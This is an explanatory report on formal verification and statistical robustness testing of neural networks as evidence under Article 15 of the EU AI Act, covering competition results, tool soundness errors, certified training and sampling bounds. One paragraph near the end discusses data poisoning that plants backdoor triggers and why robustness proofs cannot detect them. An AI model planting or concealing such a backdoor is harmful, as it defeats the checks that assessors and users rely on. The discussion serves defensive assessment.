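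Many providers of scoring systems use decision-tree ensembles instead of neural networks. Neither VNN-COMP nor ISO/IEC 24029-2, the international standard on formal methods, covers these. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as "is income above 40,000?", that lead to a leaf holding a number, and the ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees. A verifier therefore has to check combinations of leaves, one from each tree. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, as many as the on/off patterns of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network, though most combinations contain leaves that contradict each other and can be ruled out early.

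A provider can avoid this search when checking monotonicity. If no tree in the ensemble gives a lower number for a higher income, the sum of their outputs can't be lower either. The provider can impose this rule on each tree during training and then check the trees one by one, which is easy even for a large ensemble. A credit-scoring company that mainly wants this guarantee may find trees the better choice.

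### Image classifiers

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. Another 2026 benchmark contains networks with only two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of which are zero. Five tools settled every problem in it. The ViT networks are almost a thousand times smaller, but α,β-CROWN did not settle 77 of 200 problems because thousands of pixel values vary at once and the calculations are more complicated.

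VGG16, a photo classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition. The winner proved all 18 properties set for it, but some of them let only a single pixel change. Each proof covers only small changes to one photograph, so the 18 proofs are weak evidence of how the classifier handles photographs in general.

The traffic-sign results show that test accuracy alone doesn't establish robustness. The best of the three networks recognises 96 per cent of German signs correctly, but no tool proved any of the 45 specifications in 2025 or 2026. The specifications let every pixel change by between 1 and 15 brightness steps, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them. The networks store most of their weights as plus or minus one to save memory and energy, but this doesn't necessarily make them easier to verify.

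A realistic kind of perturbation can still be too small to matter. In a benchmark on indoor robots where the camera moves or turns, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. An assessor who reads "robust to camera motion" in the technical documentation should check what distance the proof covers.

### Language models

No network in the competition comes near the size of a large language model, which typically has billions of parameters. The ViT networks are transformers, like large language models, but their designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard kind of layer because transformers are so hard to verify. Researchers are working on verifying larger models. Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 paper by the team behind another tool, NeuralSAT, on a method aimed at large GPT models.

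For now, tools can verify a small network attached to a language model. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes. One version detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose this. The researchers rewrote each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and checked whether the small network gives the right class everywhere in the box. The network did so for 418 boxes and failed for 662, although they had trained it to resist such changes.

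Both results are about lists of numbers that only roughly correspond to sentences. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a counterexample inside the box may not match any sentence. A provider could use such a proof for a filter that screens a chatbot's inputs, but would still need tests with real sentences.

### Certified accuracy and its price

Certified accuracy is a fairer measure of image classifiers than the competition scores because researchers calculate it on a whole test set. The highest figures come from certified training, which uses a verifier's bounds to make networks easier to verify. Kaulen trained six networks this way for the 2026 competition and checked each on 10,000 test images with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image.

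| Image set and largest change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified plus undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 30.2% |
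| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 32.4% |

A change of 2/255 means that each colour value may move by up to two steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The last column also counts the images on which the tool ran out of time, so accuracy under the worst permitted changes must lie between the figures in the last two columns. A real attack test can give a higher figure than either because it may miss some of the worst changes.

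Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that certified training generally produces networks that are far less accurate on unaltered images than conventional training does. With certified training at 8/255, the standard network misclassifies 43 of every 100 unaltered photographs, and the provider gets proofs for 35. Few buyers would accept a declared accuracy of 57 per cent in exchange for protection against changes that people can barely see.

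A provider can choose a milder compromise by adjusting the training settings, which control how much ordinary accuracy it gives up. Kaulen and colleagues compared several training methods and found that none was best across the whole range of compromises. They also found that results at 8/255 have improved only marginally since the first methods of this kind. A provider that postpones certified training until results at that distance are much better may wait a long time.

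Published results also tend to overstate how well the methods perform, because researchers commonly adjust the training settings on the same test images they use to report the result. When Kaulen and colleagues adjusted the settings on separate images, the results were worse for every method they compared on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A provider that adjusted settings on its test data would have no independent evaluation, so an assessor should ask which data it used to choose them.

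Verification also takes a lot of computing time, and the provider has to spend it again after every retraining. Of the 60,000 attempts behind the table, 2,994 reached the limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer, using more than 800 hours in total. A shorter limit may be enough. In the experiments by Kaulen and colleagues, cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the verification time for one method from 1,311 to 208 hours and left the set of best compromises unchanged.

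### When "verified" is wrong

Verification tools can have bugs, like any other program. The α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark called SoundnessBench to expose them, using counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find. In 2025 all 50 problems contained a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found every one, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA, a tool from Munich, wrongly reported 18. NeuralSAT and CORA finished second and fourth overall. In 2026 α,β-CROWN gave a wrong answer on a new version of the benchmark.

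False proofs are a more serious problem than faulty counterexamples, because an assessor cannot tell a false proof from a true one by looking at the output. The tool Agate received 955 penalties in 2026, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples. An assessor would notice such an error by running the network on the counterexample.

A fault can also be in software that the tool's developers didn't write. Brix and colleagues describe an error in Marabou, which came third in 2024. For the ViT networks, Marabou passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could report that no solution existed where counterexamples were expected. The α,β-CROWN team, rather than Marabou's developers, discovered the error.

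In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT problems, while no other tool managed more than 123. This result remains unexplained. It may be a real advance, but ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The ViT benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. The competition awarded full points for ACT's ViT proofs because nobody could show that they were false, and a notified body would be equally unable to do so.

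Rounding causes a different kind of error. The 2025 organisers, Kaulen and colleagues, found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the two machines rounded numbers differently. They published two rankings, one strict and one that allowed a counterexample to miss by up to a millionth. Wrong answers rose from 62 under the strict rule to 495 under the tolerant one. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't claim to be sound, accounts for most of these, but the other tools' total also rose, from 7 to 58. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV came first under one rule and last under the other.

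For 2026 the organisers fixed the software version used to check counterexamples, and only an exact counterexample could overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that this makes borderline results repeatable but still dependent on the machine. A provider can avoid most borderline cases by proving that the score for the right class stays higher than the others by more than any plausible rounding difference, rather than merely higher.

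Quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, can cause much larger changes than rounding. In the earlier example of a small credit network, the network approves an applicant with an income of 60,000 euros as long as the debt stays below 17,500 euros. If the company stores the network's constants in steps of one sixteenth, 0.2 becomes 0.1875 and the limit drops to about 17,190 euros. The product would then refuse an applicant who owes 17,300 euros, whom the verified network would approve, so the company has to verify the quantised version.

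Researchers also change networks to make them verifiable. For NN4Sys, the α,β-CROWN team and its partners replaced a group of linked networks with one larger network because tools couldn't handle the switching between them. For another benchmark, the same team replaced the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network. These changes are reasonable in a competition, but a provider that verifies a simplified model has to sell that model rather than the original.

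Software that processes inputs before they reach the model can also undermine a proof. If the credit-scoring company's web form records a missing income as zero, the proof about income still holds for the network, but the applicant gets the wrong score. The provider can include such steps in the specification or test them separately, but it should state in the technical documentation which steps the proof covers.

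### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Proof certificates are meant to make proofs checkable too. The verification tool records why each branch it closed contains no counterexample. A separate, much simpler program then checks every entry, so the assessor only has to trust the checker.

In the credit network example, the proof that the network approves everyone with an income from 30,000 to 80,000 euros and debt up to 15,000 had two cases. In one, the output was y = x₁ − x₂ + 0.2, with income x₁ at least 0.3 and debt x₂ at most 0.3. The certificate would record that combining these two limits gives y ≥ 0.2. The checker would confirm that the arithmetic is right, that the formula follows from the weights, and that the two cases cover the whole region. It could do this without information about how the tool found the cases.

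Certificates can become very large because they need an entry for every closed branch. If a tool closes a million branches and stores 10,000 numbers for each, at eight bytes per number, the file is 80 gigabytes. The checker also has to calculate exactly or round safely, but the fastest tools use ordinary rounded arithmetic on graphics cards, so some of their proofs might narrowly fail the check. The checker also needs the model's weights, which a notified body can demand only as a last resort.

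The competition doesn't require certificates yet, and its organisers called them a longer-term goal in both 2025 and 2026. Certificates would be most valuable to a provider using a closed-source tool such as PyRAT, because an assessor can't check its code for bugs. But a certificate covers only the network and specification that the provider supplied, so an assessor can't tell from it whether the product uses a quantised version of that network.

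AI systems wrote large machine-checked mathematical proofs in 2026, and AI has also been used to write a network verification tool. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the tool, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 of the main-track problems, 56 fewer than the winner, with no wrong answers on that track. But nobody has proved vibecheck itself correct, so an assessor has no more reason to trust its code than that of any other tool with a clean record. AI proof-writing could help more with a certificate checker, or with the ordinary software that turns an application form into numbers, because people can state precisely what those programs should do. It is less clear that it would help with the network itself. There may be no short argument, of the kind mathematicians look for, that explains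 why a trained network has a given property, and even a very capable AI system would then have to work through a long list of cases.

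## What statistical and adversarial testing shows, and how it combines with proof

Even the best verification tools leave some cases undecided, and no proof can show how often a credit model will be right about real applicants. So a provider with proofs still has to test. Statistical testing estimates from a sample how often a system fails, while adversarial testing searches for an input that makes it fail. Both work on models far too large for today's verification tools, but neither can show that a system never fails.

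### The draft standard on statistical methods

ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a standard on statistical methods that accompanies their formal methods standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2. They circulated a draft for comment in December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and the British standards body issued it in February 2026 as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (BSI, 2026). Voting closed on 28 April, according to the Serbian register's entry, and ISO lists the project as under development. Like Part 2, it does not on its own give a presumption of conformity in the EU.

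A provider that follows the draft first describes the system's domain, the range of inputs it should handle. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions inside that range, and out-of-domain robustness concerns conditions outside it. For a system that recognises German as spoken in Germany, background noise is in-domain and Austrian German is out-of-domain. A change in the proportions of different inputs also counts as out-of-domain. If the developers assumed equal numbers of men and women but 80 per cent of actual speakers are men, performance may change even though no single voice is unusual.

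The draft includes three kinds of measurement that can lead to a pass or a fail:

- The provider can measure the drop in performance between normal and altered conditions. If a credit model is right about 91 per cent of ordinary applications and 88 per cent of those with typing errors, the drop is three points.
- It can change inputs in one known way and count how often the output responds wrongly. The draft's examples include swapping neighbouring letters in a text, which shouldn't change the result. This test doesn't need the correct answers, because it compares two outputs of the same model.
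- It can estimate the probability that a random perturbation breaks a stated property, and compare the estimate with a critical probability.

Two other methods, which analyse how the data separate into classes and how curved the model's output is, are useful only for comparing models with one another.

The provider must set its threshold before the assessment, which is consistent with the Act's requirement that thresholds be defined in advance. If the provider doesn't set one at the start of the project, it has to do so during development, in light of the model's baseline performance. An assessor should therefore ask when and why the provider chose that threshold.

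A bigger weakness of the pass rule is that the draft sets no confidence level or minimum number of trials for targeted tests. A system passes if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. A provider could run 100 trials, see no failures, and pass a threshold of 0.1 per cent, although so few trials can't rule out a true rate of almost 3 per cent.

ISO/IEC acknowledge that formal methods can give guarantees but may leave properties undecided. Statistical methods "are not sound but can explore the entire input space" and find counterexamples, although samples drawn from anywhere in that space never cover all of it. For systems that act repeatedly, ISO/IEC warn that tests can miss the sequences of actions that lead to a forbidden state, and that the probability of having missed such a sequence is hard to assess.

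### What a sample supports

If a system fails at rate p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for early medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. For 3,000 trials without a failure, p is 0.0998 per cent, so the provider can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs fail, as long as future inputs arise in the same way as the sample. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent. When there are no failures, drug safety specialists use the shortcut 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule and warns that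 an unobserved side effect may still exist.

Even at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a lender that makes 3,000 decisions has a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a system that looks low-risk per interaction can look high-risk per year, because harm accumulates across people and over time. It also describes the cautious option of judging a system by the upper confidence limit instead of the measured rate. A provider can do this without waiting for ISO and IEC to change their pass rule.

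The formula also requires independent trials. If the credit-scoring company makes 300 altered copies of each of ten applications, it has 3,000 trials but has learned about only ten applicants. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) sets out stricter conditions in response to a draft of the Act. Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company. They want the provider to describe the application precisely enough for an independent engineer to collect random cases one at a time. They also want the provider to derive minimum performance from the risk analysis and to draw a fresh sample after training.

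They also reject fixed test sets for certification, because information about the test cases would eventually leak into training. If a European robustness standard relied on one published set of perturbed inputs, developers would tune their models to that set, and the confidence limit would no longer apply to other inputs.

### Rare failures and attackers

The small credit network from the section on proofs approves an applicant who earns 60,000 euros and owes 10,000, and refuses similar applicants once their debt reaches 17,500 euros. Suppose the company tests random changes of up to 15,010 euros in income and 7,505 euros in debt. Debt then ranges from 2,495 to 17,505 euros, and the network refuses applicants only in the top five euros of that range. About one random trial in 3,000 falls there, so there is a 37 per cent chance that 3,000 trials all miss it. Someone looking for a refusal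 can find one at the first attempt by setting the debt to its maximum. The company could truthfully claim that fewer than 0.1 per cent of random changes cause a failure, but that low rate doesn't protect against someone who chooses the change deliberately.

The more inputs a model has, the further deliberate changes can move its score compared with random changes of the same size. Suppose a score depended equally on all 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph. If each number moved one step up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 55 steps' worth, the square root of 3,072. An attacker who knows which direction does harm for each number can make all the changes push the same way, moving the score by 3,072 steps' worth. Common attacks calculate these directions from the model's weights and recalculate them after each small change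 to the image.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, tested an ordinary image classifier. For photographs it had originally classified correctly, it remained correct under 97.6 per cent of random changes within a radius of 0.03, but it classified none correctly under strong attacks.

Even a very large sample can miss failures. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) tested 500 properties of a small network that predicts car collisions. Formal methods had already shown that 172 of them had counterexamples. Plain sampling, with ten billion random trials per property, found no failure for eight of those 172.

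Webb and colleagues did better with multi-level splitting, one of the methods the ISO/IEC draft cites. It starts with random inputs, keeps the tenth that come closest to failing, creates variations of those and repeats. If it reaches a failure after eight rounds, the failure rate is about one in 100 million. The method found counterexamples for all 172 properties, usually in a few seconds. To limit the number of rounds, it treats any probability below a chosen minimum as zero. Webb and colleagues warn that it may therefore be unsuitable against a capable adversary, who may need only a few inputs whose probability is below that minimum.

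A failed attack doesn't prove safety either, because a better attack may succeed. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a model trained to withstand bad random perturbations classified 33 per cent of images correctly under one standard attack, but none under a different attack. An assessor who had seen only the first result might have believed that a third of the images were safe.

Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that formal verification gives a lower bound on robustness against attack and adversarial testing gives an upper bound. The true value lies between the two. If a provider reports only one bound, the assessor has to guess the other.

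The ISO/IEC draft classes adversarial robustness as in-domain, which makes it easy to confuse random testing with adversarial testing. Nessler and colleagues argue instead that adversarial inputs usually don't come from the application's intended distribution, so a random sample can't measure the risk they pose. Their view is safer for evidence under Article 15. A provider shouldn't use a clean random sample to support a claim about attackers, however the draft classifies the test.

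### A combined case

Suppose the credit-scoring company draws 1,000 past applications at random. It wants to know for how many of them the model gives the right answer and keeps giving it under every change within a stated limit. This share is the model's robust accuracy. The verification tool proves the property for 620 applications, finds a failure for 250 and runs out of time on 130. (The 250 include applications that the model gets wrong without any change.)

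Robust accuracy on the sample is between 62 per cent, if all 130 undecided cases would fail, and 75 per cent, if all would hold. This range involves no statistical inference yet, because the tool has examined these exact applications. The company can't assume that the undecided cases would split in the same proportion as the others, since the hardest cases to settle may well be the ones closest to failing.

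To say anything about future applicants, the company has to allow for the luck of the draw. The usual 95 per cent margins are:

- 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) ≈ 3.0 percentage points at the lower end
- 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 2.7 percentage points at the upper end

Robust accuracy in the population therefore lies between about 59 and 78 per cent. Each of the 620 proofs is certain if the tool is sound, but the 59 per cent figure is a statistical claim about people whose applications nobody has examined. It depends on random sampling as much as any ordinary test result does.

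The difference can decide whether the system passes. If the company had set a minimum of 60 per cent, the proved share of 62 per cent would meet it, but the lower confidence limit of 59 per cent would not. The company should state beforehand which figure has to reach the minimum.

Most of the interval's width comes from the timeouts. If the company quadrupled its sample to 4,000 and got the same proportions, the interval would shrink only to about 60 to 76 per cent. If it instead settled all 130 undecided cases, the interval would be about six points wide. In this case, the company would do better to spend its money on computing time than on more data.

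The company can also test the undecided applications. A stronger attack might turn some of them into counterexamples and reduce the upper limit. Random testing can't move any of them into the proved group, but it can show whether accidental errors are likely to matter. If the company tries 3,000 random changes to each of the 130 and sees no failures, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence for each application that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. Across all 130, however, six or seven of these limits could be wrong on average. To have 95 per cent confidence that all the limits hold together, the company would need about 7,900 trials per application without a failure.

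### Proof first, testing first or both

Supporters of proof can point out that testing cannot rule out every failure. This matters most when an attacker chooses the inputs, or when a system makes so many decisions that even a tiny failure rate harms someone. However, *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) considers proof intractable for large language models and proposes estimating the probability that random changes to the input leave the output unchanged. A provider that accepted only proof as evidence could not sell a product built on such a model.

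One argument for testing is that a tester usually needs only a model's inputs and outputs. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage certificate for laws such as the AI Act. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of perturbations. The developer then runs RoMA, a statistical tool that randomly alters an input many times and each time records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. RoMA fits a bell curve to these values to estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer.

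On small aircraft networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact formal counts by less than 1 per cent. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. A notified body could repeat such a test without asking for the weights. Setting the threshold publicly is also a good idea for proofs, since someone has to decide how large a perturbation a system should withstand.

The method is much less convincing for very rare failures. Levy and Perl use the example of an automatic braking system held to aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They say the developer can calculate the necessary sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, but they don't give the number. A margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence requires about 2.3 billion billion images. Even the simpler formula for a test without failures requires 4.6 billion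 trials.

The bell curve doesn't solve this, because it has to be accurate far out in the tail, where there are no data to check it. When researchers tested language models with random typing errors, the results often failed the check for a bell curve. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figure, but that error is 1.7 million times a one-in-a-billion limit. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and leave certification of a real one to future work. Their certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, fairness or inputs outside the stated domain, so it could support only part of a file under Article 15.

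Proof and testing fail in different places, which is the best reason to use both:

| Question | Proof | Random sample | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can any change within the limit cause a failure? | Settles it, if the tool finishes | Finds only fairly common failures | Settles it only by finding one |
| How often will ordinary inputs fail? | Only for an assumed distribution | Estimates the rate | No answer |
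| Is the model right about real cases? | No answer | Estimates it, given correct labels | No answer |
| Are there problems nobody thought to specify? | No answer | May reveal some | May reveal some |
| Does the finished product behave like the verified model? | Only if the proof covers the whole product | Can reveal differences | Can reveal differences |

Attacks take little computing time, so a provider can run them first to avoid wasting time on proofs of false properties. It can then attempt proofs for the inputs where the attacks failed, and concentrate random tests where the verification tool can neither prove nor disprove the property.

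Mangal (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed combining the last two steps. Abstract interpretation, which calculates with whole regions of inputs, identifies the regions where a failure might occur, and sampling then concentrates on those. Suppose a tool proves a property for regions that contain 99.9 per cent of applicants. If the company then draws 3,000 random applicants from the remaining 0.1 per cent and sees no failures, the overall failure rate is below 0.1 per cent of 0.1 per cent, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about three million clean trials for the same result. However, the company has to know what share of applicants falls in each region, and Webb and colleagues note that this kind of targeted sampling works poorly with large numbers of inputs.

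How much weight each method deserves depends on the product. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness has no meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and against what. They note that protection against attackers is crucial for a self-driving car but not necessarily for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. Good random tests may be enough for the forecast, but they would miss the most dangerous inputs for the car.

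### When the population changes after release

A test result can go out of date without any change to the model. Suppose small typing errors flip the credit model's decision for 1 per cent of self-employed applicants and for nobody else. If 2 per cent of applicants are self-employed, the overall failure rate is 0.02 per cent, and a random sample of 3,000 is more likely than not to contain no failures. The company correctly reports a rate below 0.1 per cent. A year later, another bank starts using the model, and 30 per cent of its applicants are self-employed. The failure rate at that bank is 0.3 per cent, three times the reported limit.

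A global proof, such as one that a higher income never lowers the score, still holds after this change because it doesn't depend on how common each kind of applicant is. Local proofs also remain true, but they cover only inputs close to last year's applicants, so the company has to measure certified accuracy again. No proof protects against a change in the facts the model is supposed to predict. If a recession makes people with average incomes default more often, the model can keep every proven property and still produce inaccurate scores.

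Nessler and colleagues call such shifts an unsolved problem for certification. Under the ISO/IEC draft, the provider monitors for them by regularly collecting data that represent current use and checking those data against the original thresholds, more often when the risk is higher. If the system keeps learning, the provider has to test it on both the old and the new data. Monitoring detects a shift only after it has begun to affect people, and for credit decisions the correct answers may not be known for years.

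The Act does not set a date on which the evidence expires. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) criticizes the Act's conformity assessment for stating no confidence level, no period of validity and no tolerable share of unacceptable systems. A provider can supply much of this by recording the population and dates behind each sample, the confidence level, and the change in applicants that would trigger a new test. For a proof, the provider can record the permitted input range and add a check to the running product that flags any application outside it.

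## Which of the Act's terms can be stated as provable properties

Some phrases in Article 15 are easy to restate as properties that a tool can prove, while others can barely be restated that way. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), an analysis of the Act's high-risk requirements, divides Article 15 into eight requirements. Six concern risks specific to AI, and the other two concern process and documentation, which no proof about a model can satisfy.

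### "Appropriate level" and "consistently"

Nolte and colleagues infer from the Act's other articles that the provider must set the "appropriate level" in light of the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance it against the other requirements and keep updating it. The closest a tool can come is to prove that the model respects a limit someone has already chosen, for example that a 2 per cent error in stated income never moves a credit score by more than 15 points. Whether 15 points is low enough is a judgement about lending, and the answer can change while the proof stays valid, for instance if competitors reduce the figure for their models to five.

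The Act doesn't define what it means to perform "consistently" throughout a system's lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues suggest looking at how much a metric varies over time. Measuring that variation requires monitoring the system. For example, a model that is correct in 91, 90, 92 and 89 per cent of cases in four successive quarters has the same average accuracy as one that scores 95, 86, 94 and 87 per cent, but its standard deviation is 1.1 points instead of 4.

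Part of consistency is provable, though. If f_old and f_new are successive releases of a model, the provider can try to prove that:

|f_new(x) − f_old(x)| ≤ δ, for every valid application x

A tool can check a limit on how far a model's outputs may change between releases by analysing the two versions together. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether two ReLU networks agree exactly is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is about as hard as ordinary verification. The limit protects applicants from erratic changes, but it also restricts how far the company can correct a faulty release.

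Even an unchanged model can perform inconsistently. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, built features from borrowers' payment histories that can never lower a risk score when a balance or an arrears figure rises. That guarantee holds in every period. But when Tan trained on mortgages from a boom and tested on mortgages from a crisis, whose default rates differed sevenfold, the features helped or hurt performance depending on training's random starting point. Adjusting the features with public economic data produced a small, repeatable gain and kept the guarantee intact.

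### Declared accuracy

A proof can't supply the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. At most, it can add certified accuracy on a fixed test set.

The choice of metric also affects how robust a system looks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 borrowers later default. On clean applications, the credit-scoring company's model flags 80 of the defaulters and 50 other borrowers, so it classifies 93 per cent of borrowers correctly. When the applications contain typing errors, it flags only 60 of the defaulters and the same 50 others, so it classifies 91 per cent correctly. The company can report a drop of two points in overall accuracy or 20 points in the share of defaulters caught. Nolte and colleagues call for research on this kind of "robustness hacking". A formal specification is open to the same abuse, since a provider can prove that the approval decision is stable and leave out the interest rate.

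### Errors, faults and fallback

Taken literally, "as resilient as possible" compares a system with every other system the provider could have built, and no verification tool can examine all of those. A tool can prove that one model's output stays within a limit under a list of errors. The provider can then repeat the proof for several candidate models and explain in the documentation why it didn't choose the most resilient one, for instance because that model detected far fewer defaulters.

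The article covers faults within the system as well as in its surroundings. Most verification research varies the inputs and keeps the weights fixed, but a memory fault can change a weight. If the weights can vary too, the tool has to handle products of two unknowns instead of unknown inputs multiplied by known numbers. Wurm shows that verification then becomes as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers, even for networks without ReLUs, which are otherwise easy to verify. A provider would do better to store a checksum, a short code computed from the weights, and prove that the software will not score anyone when the checksum no longer matches.

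Fail-safe plans are optional under Article 15, but they are among the easiest parts of the article to formalise, because the switch to a backup is usually ordinary software with a short list of triggers. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act into two types of check, controls and tests. It classes human fallback as a control, which the assessor confirms is present. The scheme has no separate category for proof, but a proof could strengthen this control by showing that the fallback starts in every listed case as well as that it exists.

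Feedback loops are harder to state as provable properties. The article's specific rule applies to systems that keep learning after sale, but Nolte and colleagues point out that a fixed model can also change the population it assesses, and that the provider may have to address this under the general rule on consistency. Suppose a lower credit score leads to a higher interest rate, which raises the borrower's monthly instalments and lowers the next score. A tool might prove that the score falls by at most 2 points for every 100 euros of instalments. If a score one point lower adds at most 20 euros to next year's instalments, then an error of one point causes an error of at most 0.4 points next year and 0.16 the year after, and it keeps shrinking. If it adds 60 euros, the error can grow by a fifth every year. The proof covers only how instalments affect the score, so the company has to estimate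 from data how the score affects instalments.

### Attackers

Nolte and colleagues call it artificial for the article to separate robustness, which covers accidents, from cybersecurity, which covers attacks. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers both, and a certificate under that law can count towards the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The Commission's expert group on AI had placed resistance to attack under "technical robustness" in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and the Commission moved it to cybersecurity only when it proposed the AI Act.

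*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) still uses the older meaning of robustness. It describes robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to get around its safeguards, and discusses accidental causes separately. The wording of Article 15 supports Nolte and colleagues' reading, because errors and faults appear in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5.

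The distinction between accidents and attacks matters even when a proof covers every small change regardless of cause. Nolte and colleagues note that systems must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks, with measures that suit the risks. An assessor concerned about typing errors could therefore ask why the proved distance isn't larger, while one concerned about fraud could ask whether it matches a realistic threat. A loan applicant who overstates their income fits neither paragraph well, because the false figure is deliberate but an applicant invited to fill in the form is hardly an "unauthorised" third party.

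Paragraph 5 also lists data poisoning, through which an attacker can plant a backdoor, a pattern that forces a chosen result whenever it appears in an input. A proof of local robustness doesn't rule this out, because the pattern may be larger than the proved distance. To find a backdoor, a tool has to ask whether any pattern exists that works on all inputs. Wurm proves that no reasonable number of robustness checks can settle this in general, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is wrong. (The result applies to patterns whose values come from a fixed list.)

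### The mapping

| Article 15 | Nearest formal property | Assumptions | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate level" | The output respects a chosen limit for all stated inputs | The limit suits the system's purpose and the state of the art | That the limit is appropriate |
| Perform "consistently" | Each release keeps the listed properties and stays within δ of the last one | The model doesn't change between releases | Accuracy when the population changes |
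| Declared accuracy metrics | Certified accuracy on a fixed test set | The labels are right and hold for all nearby inputs | Accuracy on future cases |
| "As resilient as possible" to errors and faults | The output stays within a limit under listed errors | The list and the sizes are realistic | Unlisted errors, and whether a better system was possible |
| Backup or fail-safe plans | Every listed trigger starts the fallback | The system detects the trigger and the hardware works | Whether the fallback decides well and in time |
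| Feedback loops | The effect of an error shrinks with each round | A limit on how people respond to the output | That people respond as assumed |
| Adversarial examples | No permitted change moves the output past a limit | The attacker can change only the listed inputs, by the listed amounts | Larger changes and other attacks, such as poisoned data |

### Robustness of what, and to what

Nearly every assumption in the table depends on the product, so Tamponi and colleagues want providers to decide what must stay stable, and against what, before they measure anything. The right metric depends on which mistakes do harm. A filter that selects videos for children should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it blocks some harmless clips, while a shop may accept false alarms from a system that detects shoplifters.

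Their main example compares two published studies that used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. In the first, researchers trained a model to recognise kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested it on slides from Aachen. They attacked it with six methods at three strengths each, and measured the drop in AUC (how well the model ranks diseased cases above healthy ones) and the share of attacks that succeeded. In the second, researchers trained a model to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen. They tested whether the model still worked on X-rays from the United States, but did not test it against attacks.

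The kidney case can be stated as a provable property. A tool can calculate the lowest and highest score each image could get under small pixel changes. Comparing the lowest scores of the diseased images with the highest scores of the healthy ones gives a guaranteed minimum AUC for that test set. The tuberculosis case can't be stated this way, because the machines, patients and other lung diseases all differ between Shenzhen and America, and nobody has a formula that turns an X-ray from one into an X-ray from the other. The provider has to collect American X-rays and test the model on them.

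Tamponi and colleagues conclude that horizontal standards, which apply to all sectors and types of AI, are too general for robustness and leave providers to make arbitrary choices. They criticise the JRC for wanting standards that are both general and precise enough for specific uses, which they consider hardly feasible. They propose a common core with sector standards beneath it, each listing the relevant perturbations, and a shared repository of methods that providers can add to.

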